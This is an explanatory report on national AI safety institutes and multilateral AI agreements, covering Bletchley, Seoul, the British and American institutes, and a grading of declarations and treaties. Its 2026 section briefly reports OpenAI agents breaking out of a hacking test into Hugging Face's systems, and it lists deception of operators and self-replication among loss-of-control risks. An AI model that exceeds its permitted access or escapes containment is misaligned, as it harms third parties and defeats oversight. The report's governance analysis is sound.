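# National AI Safety Institutes and Multilateral AI Agreements: Why States Choose One, the Other or Both

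## How national institutes and international declarations began together

A national AI safety institute is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that mainly tests and studies the safety or security of advanced artificial intelligence. A multilateral AI agreement is a text that three or more states accept, whether or not it is legally binding. The first institute and the first broad declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI both date from the two-day summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government, which launched the first institute, did not see the two as rival answers to one problem, though they can look that way because a state may build its own testers or seek promises from other states.

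### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model when governments met at Bletchley that November, but it no longer is. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses much the same definition but also includes some narrower systems that could cause harm. The governments singled out frontier models because nobody fully understands what they can do, which makes their risks hard to predict. They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

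An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might check, for example, whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to make a chemical weapon. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, ministers listed four areas for early evaluations:

- capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse
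- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or self-replication

The institute's evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and it would not certify any system as "safe".

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its developer releases it. The timing matters because if testers find a dangerous capability after release, users already have it. In 2023 the leading companies pledged early access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British team that became the AI Safety Institute, and by February 2024 the institute had reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing. Access depended on the companies' permission because the institute's founding paper gave it no power to demand a model. Ministers wrote only that they would "seek"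 the same access for the institute that companies had promised the taskforce.

A declaration is a multilateral text in which states set out aims or political commitments without creating legal duties. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, the signatories "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". A treaty, or convention, is a written agreement that binds states under international law. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature, which creates legal obligations for states that ratify it.

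### Bletchley, November 2023

The British institute grew out of a domestic project that began before the summit. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the institute in November. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the plan for the institute on 26 October, a week before the summit opened.

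In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that Britain needed an institute to test AI models. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies that built it, and that competition gave them reasons to hurry. Only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and only nation states had the power and legitimacy to protect their people. Because Parliament could not yet write sensible laws for a technology that nobody fully understood, the state should first build its own capacity to test models rather than rush to regulate them. Sunak added that Britain could not do this alone because AI crosses borders, and he introduced the summit as the second part of the same plan. He wanted it to produce a first international statement on the nature of the risks, along with a panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change,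 which assesses climate science for governments. He had also invited China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

So Sunak offered the institute as an alternative to early regulation, not to diplomacy. By his own reasoning it could not have replaced diplomacy, because one country's testers cannot deal with a cross-border risk alone.

On 1 November, the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Declaration, with the United States and China among the signatories (UK government, 2023). They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop their own policies in response, which could differ according to national circumstances and law. The policies listed included tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability", the closest the Declaration comes to mentioning an institute. Mohanty and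 Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, count the Declaration among the texts that endorse the idea of institutes. That seems generous, since a government could develop such capability in many other ways.

A smaller group made the firmer link a day later, on 2 November, when leaders from ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies and company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to discuss testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's record of the session as chair, describes the new institute as Britain's "contribution to this collaboration". The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They also planned to share results, where it was safe, with the countries where a model would be used.

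China agreed to the Declaration on the Wednesday but does not appear among the participants in Thursday's testing session. Neither do India, Brazil, Kenya or most of the other signatories. Many more states would therefore discuss the risks than would test for them, and a country with no frontier developer would depend on whatever results the testing states chose to share.

Some of the institute's first duties were international. Its founding paper made it the secretariat for a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, which the countries at the summit had agreed to. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair the report, and those countries would supply its advisory panel. Ministers also wrote that the institute's evidence would lay foundations for "technically grounded international governance". The institute began with two partnerships, one with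 the institute that the United States was setting up and one with the government of Singapore. In a statement accompanying the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the British and American institutes would work "in lockstep". The German government was cooler and said it was "interestedly taking notice".

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the British government, which openly had other motives. Sunak told his audience that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment, and the founding paper refers to deepening the country's stake in a strategically important technology. The institute and the Declaration could probably each have existed without the other. The taskforce was at work months before the summit, and 28 countries could have agreed the Declaration without an institute. There is good evidence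 for the more modest claim that one government planned both, announced both in a single speech, completed both within two days, and gave the institute work that made sense only with other governments as its audience.

Other states soon followed. The United States announced its institute in the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Mohanty and Bharadwaj add Singapore, Canada and the EU, and report that people had begun to call the process the "Bletchley effect". The label fits the American and Japanese institutes. Araujo and colleagues find that the process leading to Bletchley heavily influenced both, although they do not try to explain why the model emerged. The label fits the EU less well. European officials had begun to design an institution for governing AI in 2021, and the AI Office they launched in early 2024 regulates a whole market, which the British institute was never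 meant to do. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre.

### Seoul, May 2024

At Bletchley the institute was separate from the Declaration, but six months later, at a Seoul summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, governments included institutes in the text. On 21 May, leaders of the same ten countries that had attended the testing session, along with the EU, adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). In its fourth paragraph, they support efforts "to create or expand AI safety institutes" and similar bodies, and undertake to promote cooperation by "nurturing networks" between them.

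An annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), sets out what cooperation between institutes might involve. Institutes could share information about what models can do and where they fail, monitor harms and incidents, exchange or jointly build evaluations, and set up common technical resources. The leaders also wanted their methods to be interoperable, which in practice means that an institute in Tokyo could use a result from London without repeating the work. They stated a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

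The Statement's wording is noncommittal. The steps "may include" those on the list, and several apply only "where appropriate". The leaders set no deadline, committed no money and named nobody to run the network. Even so, founding an institute had until then been a choice about a government's own administration, and after Seoul it also gave a state a way to take part in this international cooperation.

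The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement on 22 May, the day after the leaders' session. India joined the ministerial statement but was not among the ten countries in the leaders' declaration. A month later, Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that having its own institute would secure India's place in later talks on AI safety. Their argument shows how a declaration without legal force could still give a state a reason to set up a national institute, though as advocacy it does not show why any government acted as it did.

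By the autumn of 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or a close equivalent: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China was not on their list. Several Chinese organisations had formed an AI Safety Network, but the government seemed to have little part in it. The international network of institutes that leaders had wanted at Seoul first met in San Francisco that November.

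### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Several bodies dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute*, and the network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. Calls for international control were also returning. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). In July 2026 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were supposed to be confined to a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluation group, published an investigation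 in August. A year after the red-lines appeal, the heads of leading AI firms made their own appeal to the United Nations, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic called badly managed AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a Paris Call for independent evaluations and better incident reporting. It had no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026), and the British and Japanese prime ministers responded by pointing to the expertise of their national institutes. Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*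 (2026). The summit itself was not intended to produce a treaty, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Meanwhile, the US president, Donald Trump, had declared his country's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces a British AI Safety Institute |
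| 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration |
| 2 November 2023 | The UK launches its institute as the Bletchley summit closes |
| February 2024 | Japan establishes its institute |
| 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU adopt the Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent |
| November 2024 | The international network of institutes meets for the first time |
| February 2025 | The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
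| December 2025 | The network drops "safety" from its name |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face |
| 9 November 2026 | Macron announces the Paris Call |
| 23 November 2026 | Guterres calls in Bridgetown for a multilateral framework within a year |

In 2023 Britain could pay for an institute and host a summit in the same week, so it never had to rank them. Many governments have less money and fewer specialists, and some have more to fear from outside scrutiny. They have to decide whether to start with a national institute or a multilateral agreement, and whether the other is worth adding. That depends on what each can do that the other cannot, which the events at Bletchley and Seoul did not settle.

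## What a national AI safety institute is and what it may do

A national AI safety institute tests and studies models, but in most countries it cannot order a company to do anything. Some older public bodies whose work looks similar can give companies orders.

A regulator applies binding rules and can punish firms that break them. In the United States, the federal road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the measurements and sets national safety standards. The Associated Press used this example in November 2026, in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, to show how differently the country treats AI models. An AI safety institute does the equivalent of the crash tests and may publish the results, but another body has to write and enforce any rules.

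A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes technical specifications that companies can adopt and governments can put into law. AI safety institutes often help with this work, and the American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Unlike a standards body, which can do its job without running a model, an institute has little to offer unless it tests models.

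An institute normally examines a product with its developer's knowledge and can publish much of what it learns, whereas an intelligence agency collects information that its targets want to hide. The two do work together, because testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon involves state secrets.

### The choices a founding government makes

Governments have built quite different bodies within this definition, and the first difference is in their mandates. Britain, the United States and Japan gave their institutes a narrow mandate, the safety of advanced AI. Araujo and colleagues think this was sensible, because ordinary ministries can deal with AI in hospitals or schools but cannot keep up with the most advanced models. Their argument is weaker for a country with other priorities. They note that the discussion in India in 2024 was largely about health, education and agriculture,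 which a narrow institute would mostly not have covered.

An institute's legal basis affects how long it lasts. Most governments created theirs by executive decision, which is quick but leaves the next government free to rename, move or close the institute. South Korea's AI Basic Act, by contrast, provides for a safety institute in law. The act has been in force since January 2026, and a minister could not abolish that provision without parliament's approval.

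A government must also choose which ministry will host the institute. Britain first chose its science ministry, Japan its economy ministry and the United States its Commerce Department. The choice determines whom the head of the institute answers to and often which risks get attention. France put its institute partly under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, which suggests that it saw AI testing as a security matter from the start.

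Staff and budget limit how much of its mandate an institute can carry out. In 2024 the British institute had dozens of researchers and the American one about a dozen people, according to Araujo and colleagues. Both recruited well-known specialists, and other governments can copy the institutes' structure more easily than they can hire such people. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered a method of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop the idea of making AI systems safer by having them debate each other.

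Access to models can be voluntary or compulsory. With voluntary access, the developer decides which models the institute sees and when. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institute still benefits from being part of the state, because a company that refuses access may later face stricter rules. Compulsory access doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, but a legislature must first grant the power, and courts may have to settle disputes about it.

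An institute also needs to know whether it may publish its findings. Findings that stay inside government can inform ministers, but outside researchers cannot check them and other states cannot use them. In December 2025 the British institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. The science ministry said the report would be published regularly and was not meant to make policy recommendations (DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Technical bodies often make this compromise, keeping their independence on the facts by staying out of policy debates.

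None of the nine institutes compared below can stop a release, which is the strongest power a government could give them. An institute that finds a dangerous capability can warn the developer and the government, but it depends on one of them to act. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece by a Labour politician, proposes turning the British institute into a regulator that would enforce a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans. It argues that the institute already has the expertise. Araujo and colleagues, however, argue that the early institutes benefited from having no such power, since enforcement brings procedures and political conflict that would slow a small team. Both points seem right to me, as a government would gain an informed enforcer but lose some speed.

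### What the 2024 study found

Araujo and colleagues compared the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan, which they call the "first wave", with similar bodies elsewhere. They found that all three were small government bodies that focused on safety, relied on technical specialists and had no regulatory powers.

The institutes shared three functions. They did research, such as the British work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. They helped develop standards, such as the American institute's draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models. They also cooperated with companies, academics and other governments. Evaluations were part of all three functions, because a test can answer a research question, become the basis of a standard and give governments something concrete to share.

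The institutes resembled one another partly in what they planned to do. By late 2024 only the British institute had published substantial work on actual evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans and showed some signs of activity. Japan's had announced that it would not conduct research and development, and it seemed likely to use tests built by others. So a government that announced an "AI safety institute" in 2024 could not necessarily test a frontier model.

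By then, critics had found several weaknesses in safety institutes, which Araujo and colleagues summarise. An institute devoted to severe risks may neglect fairness and bias, or national competitiveness. It may also duplicate the work of existing bodies; NIST, for example, already had a separate programme that planned to evaluate models. An institute that works closely with companies may find it hard to judge them impartially.

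The study describes these bodies well but gives less support for its claims about why they worked. It credits the institutes' small size and distance from ordinary politics with helping them move quickly, but it draws on less than a year of experience and includes no comparison with institutes that lacked those traits. The British and American governments have since brought their institutes closer to political leaders.

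### The British institute since 2025

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by the science ministry (DSIT), listed weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle explained that its staff were scientists and should not act as politicians.

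The government narrowed the institute's mandate by dropping biased outputs, which the founding paper of 2023 had included among the effects on society that the institute would evaluate. Peter Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, but that is true only of the tests for weapons and hacking, which it had run from the beginning.

A larger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the science ministry. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's own office took charge of overall strategy. In September the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair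 of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. This is a serious risk for the institute because its main asset is its staff. But the institute also gained Prime Minister Burnham's attention. On 29 November it wrote to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this was highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and used it to argue for an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

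10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter. The letter appeared on the government's website under the name of his office. This openness was welcome, but a prime minister who disliked the institute's advice would have had no evident duty to release it.

The institute still has no statute of its own. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had introduced no bill by December 2025, as the LabourList writer complained. The effect was clear in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In a reply reported in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office said that the institute continued to work with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release,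 but it did not claim that Anthropic had been obliged to cooperate.

### The American center in late 2026

Joe Biden's administration founded the American institute as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium kept task groups on risks and on chemical and biological security, so it still covers safety.

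CAISI's latest name resulted from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order gave the center no new powers.

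CAISSI is still formally a division of the Commerce Department within NIST, but the White House has taken a growing part in running it. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to both men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

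The center was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. La Nación reports that the center has also stopped publishing its research.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports on the safety of particular systems. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. There is little evidence for either view so far, though the silence since the summer fits the critics' fear better.

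The center is still working. In May 2026 it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

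CAISI is easy to confuse with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy. The Force does not test models. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton said they had 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that they will also review how the government learns of AI-related breaches and hacks, and recommend improvements under existing authorities.

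No published account of the Force puts Clayton in charge of CAISSI. The center's officials answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, and Trump named neither man as a leader of the Force. The Force could still decide the center's future, since its report is supposed to recommend what the federal government should do.

In a separate arrangement, the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, the heads of leading technology companies agreed with Trump to set voluntary standards for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems. The reported terms leave this assessment to the auditors and include no role for CAISSI. The Accord is therefore a promise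 by companies to their own government, not a regulation or a multilateral agreement, and nobody can enforce it in court.

### Nine institutes compared

The British and American budgets in the table are from 2026. The other amounts date from when governments founded or announced the bodies, so they show scale rather than current spending. A dash means no reliable figure is available.

| Country | Body and starting date | Place in government | Money | Main role |
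|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, November 2023 | Cabinet Office | About $80 million a year, calculated from the American figure | Tests frontier models and publishes findings |
| United States | CAISSI (formerly CAISI), November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | $10 million a year | Tests models by agreement with companies |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | — | Studies test methods and prepares standards |
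| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, designated in May 2024 | A university centre with government backing | $37 million for setup in 2022 | Research |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | A state research institute under the science ministry | — | Research and testing |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | Carries out and funds research |
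| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, January 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | — | Links existing public bodies |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025 | Industry ministry | A$29.9 million | Tests systems and advises regulators |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry | — | Spreads research across universities and other partners |

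The British institute has an unusually large budget. The American institute has only $10 million, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States. Araujo and colleagues recorded the same sum for 2024/2025. The table also shows that governments use the word "institute" loosely. The French and Indian institutes mainly coordinate the work of other organisations, and Singapore gave an existing centre a new title.

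### Two hard cases

The EU AI Office is hard to classify because it has powers that the national institutes lack. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those rules, and it can demand documents from a provider. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if a model may pose risks on a European scale, the Office can evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including its source code. The Commission can then tell the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

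Araujo and colleagues treated the EU AI Office as related to the first institutes but not as one of them. The Office has an AI safety unit, evaluates models, and represents the EU at meetings of institutes. But its main work is applying a law to a market, which makes it a regulator. It is probably best described as a regulator with something like an institute inside it. The case shows that institutes commonly lack legal power but don't have to. A government could give its testers the right to demand access to a model without turning all of their work into enforcement.

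The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025. It links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead of employing a large testing staff of its own. Its members study and test advanced models, and the association gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to.

Linking existing bodies does not disqualify the Chinese association, since France's institute does the same. Its mandate raises more doubt. The French prime minister's office helps steer the French institute, while outsiders cannot easily tell what authority the Chinese government has given the association. The association also seems mainly to handle representation and exchange, leaving the testing to its members. Under the definition used here, it is better described as a counterpart to an institute. The difference may not matter to a foreign government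 that wants to discuss test methods with Chinese experts, but it would matter a great deal to one that wanted the Chinese state to endorse a result.

### Why institutes spread

Within about two years of the Bletchley summit, governments in Europe, Asia, North America and Australia had founded or announced institutes. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one can apply to the same country.

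Governments may have set up institutes because they needed the expertise. If only companies understand their models, a state needs its own specialists to judge the companies' claims. This explanation fits Britain, which spent heavily and hired researchers. It also fits the American agreements of May 2026. Trump's administration had favoured leaving AI companies alone, but Anthropic had recently announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding critical weaknesses in software. ABC Color says this announcement was probably a decisive factor in the government's change of approach. The explanation fits Japan less well, since it planned from the start to rely on research by others.

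Governments may also have copied one another. Japan's institute took its name and much of its design from the British process. The LabourList writer, an advocate, claims that the British institute also inspired the American center and a Chinese safety network. Simple copying is doubtful in the American case, because the two governments announced their institutes in the same month and were working together. Australia's choice of name is better evidence of copying. It announced an "AI Safety Institute" nine months after Britain had dropped the word "safety", which suggests that governments were following the 2023 model and not Britain's later changes to it.

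Prestige probably played a part as well. An institute lets a government show that it belongs among the leading countries in AI. Britain, South Korea, France and India each founded or announced an institute within about thirteen months of hosting a global AI summit. The French government announced its institute less than two weeks before leaders arrived in Paris for the summit. This timing suggests that prestige mattered, but countries that can host such a summit are also more likely to have the money and scientists for an institute. Canada and Australia founded institutes without hosting a summit.

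The last explanation is that an institute offers an alternative to regulation. A government that fears slowing its industry can point to its testers as proof that it is acting. Sunak openly preferred building capacity to writing early rules, and three years later the UK still has the institute and no law on frontier models. Australia also fits, because its government decided in late 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws and to fund an institute that would advise regulators. South Korea and the EU do not fit. South Korea passed a law that both imposes duties on companies and provides for an institute, and the EU introduced its testers together with its regulation.

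Expertise seems to best explain the few institutes that can test frontier models. Imitation and prestige better explain the smaller bodies, some of which began with little more than a name and a host organisation. The wish to avoid regulation explains why so many governments were willing to create an institute but not to give it any power over the companies it tests.

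## What a multilateral AI agreement binds states to do

Governments have given their AI safety institutes little power over companies, and they have been similarly cautious about making commitments to each other. Most multilateral texts on advanced AI, from the Bletchley Declaration onwards, create no legal duties. Some still contain promises specific enough for a journalist to show that a government has broken them, while others are too vague for any government to breach.

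### Obligation, precision and delegation

A common way to describe such differences comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal. They grade an agreement from low to high on three dimensions.

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment binds those who accept it. Unconditional duties under international law are the most binding, followed by duties with escape clauses, then recommendations, and finally texts whose signatories expressly deny any intention to be legally bound.

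Precision is how clearly the rules define what they require, allow or forbid. A promise to report every accident within three days is precise, while a promise to act responsibly is not. With the least precise rules, nobody could determine whether a party had complied.

Delegation is the authority that the parties give to someone else to interpret or enforce the rules, monitor conduct or settle disputes. It is high when a court can issue judgments that bind the parties, and near its lowest when they only have a forum for further negotiation.

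Legal obligation, precision and delegation can vary separately, so a state can join a binding agreement and still promise very little. Abbott and colleagues cite the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which was a binding treaty but had imprecise rules and little delegation.

### Five texts and their grades

Companies made the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. No state is a party, so they are not a multilateral agreement, but governments arranged them and still cite them. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The companies described the commitments as "voluntary", which determines their grade for obligation.

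The companies' commitments were more precise than most that governments have made. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would handle severe risks, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was "intolerable", and the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. Anyone could check by the summit whether a framework had appeared. But each company chose its own thresholds, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both comply. The companies also delegated almost no authority, because they had only to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks.

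**The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence** is the only treaty of the five. Ten parties signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Canada, Japan and Switzerland were among those that signed in 2025. The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened, it had still not reached that number. The Council's treaty office keeps the official count. The convention's high grade for obligation is based on its repeated use of "shall", but the grade applies only to states that ratify, and only once the convention is in force.

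The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its "national security interests", although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all, and it covers research on systems not yet available for use only if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is debatable whether a break-in by AI agents during a company's own test would meet that condition.

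A government must apply the convention to its own use of AI and to companies that act on its behalf. For other private activity, which includes most of what frontier developers do, it must "address" the risks, but it may do this through "other appropriate measures" instead of the convention's own duties. Precision is low because this wording gives governments wide discretion. Delegation is also low because the parties report to a conference made up of themselves and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

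Governments agreed the New Delhi declaration at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Close to 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China. They supported AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust" and listed voluntary initiatives on access to AI and shared technical tools. It is hard to think of a government action that would clearly breach the declaration, and this vagueness probably helps explain why so many endorsed it.

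Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The official list of that date (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) has 22 signatories from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some press counts differ, which may be because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries a day later, though a late endorsement could also explain the difference.

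The leaders "call for" action, mostly by others. They want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give evaluators "sufficient access", but they don't define how much access is sufficient. It is odd that they ask companies to adopt mandatory testing, because they run governments and could propose laws to require it. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

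The leaders' boldest proposal concerns delegation. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Such an agency would earn a high grade for delegation, but a request to explore creating one does not count. The leaders created no agency, set no thresholds and established no compulsory testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

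Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together on 9 November 2026, but official lists of the signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

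The Canadian prime minister's office listed only six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its list, relayed in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* also counts six state signatories, and reports that the three disputed countries all took part in the meeting. Six states are certain, but Dutch officials may have listed participants as signatories, or the other three may have joined after the Canadian list came out.

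Macron said afterwards that he had "secured commitments from everyone" (NDTV, *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). About 50 people took part, but even the Canadian list has only 20 signatories, and the United States attended without signing.

The grades below concern wording. They do not measure how well anyone has behaved.

| Text | Who accepted it | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
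|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at the start | None in law: "voluntary" | Medium: a deadline, but thresholds that companies set themselves | None: outsiders take part "if at all" |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, September 2024 | Ten signatories on the first day, more since | High for states that ratify, once in force: "shall" | Low: "other appropriate measures" | Low: reports to a conference of the parties |
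| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Close to 90 countries and organisations | None in law: voluntary initiatives | Very low: "secure, trustworthy and robust" | None |
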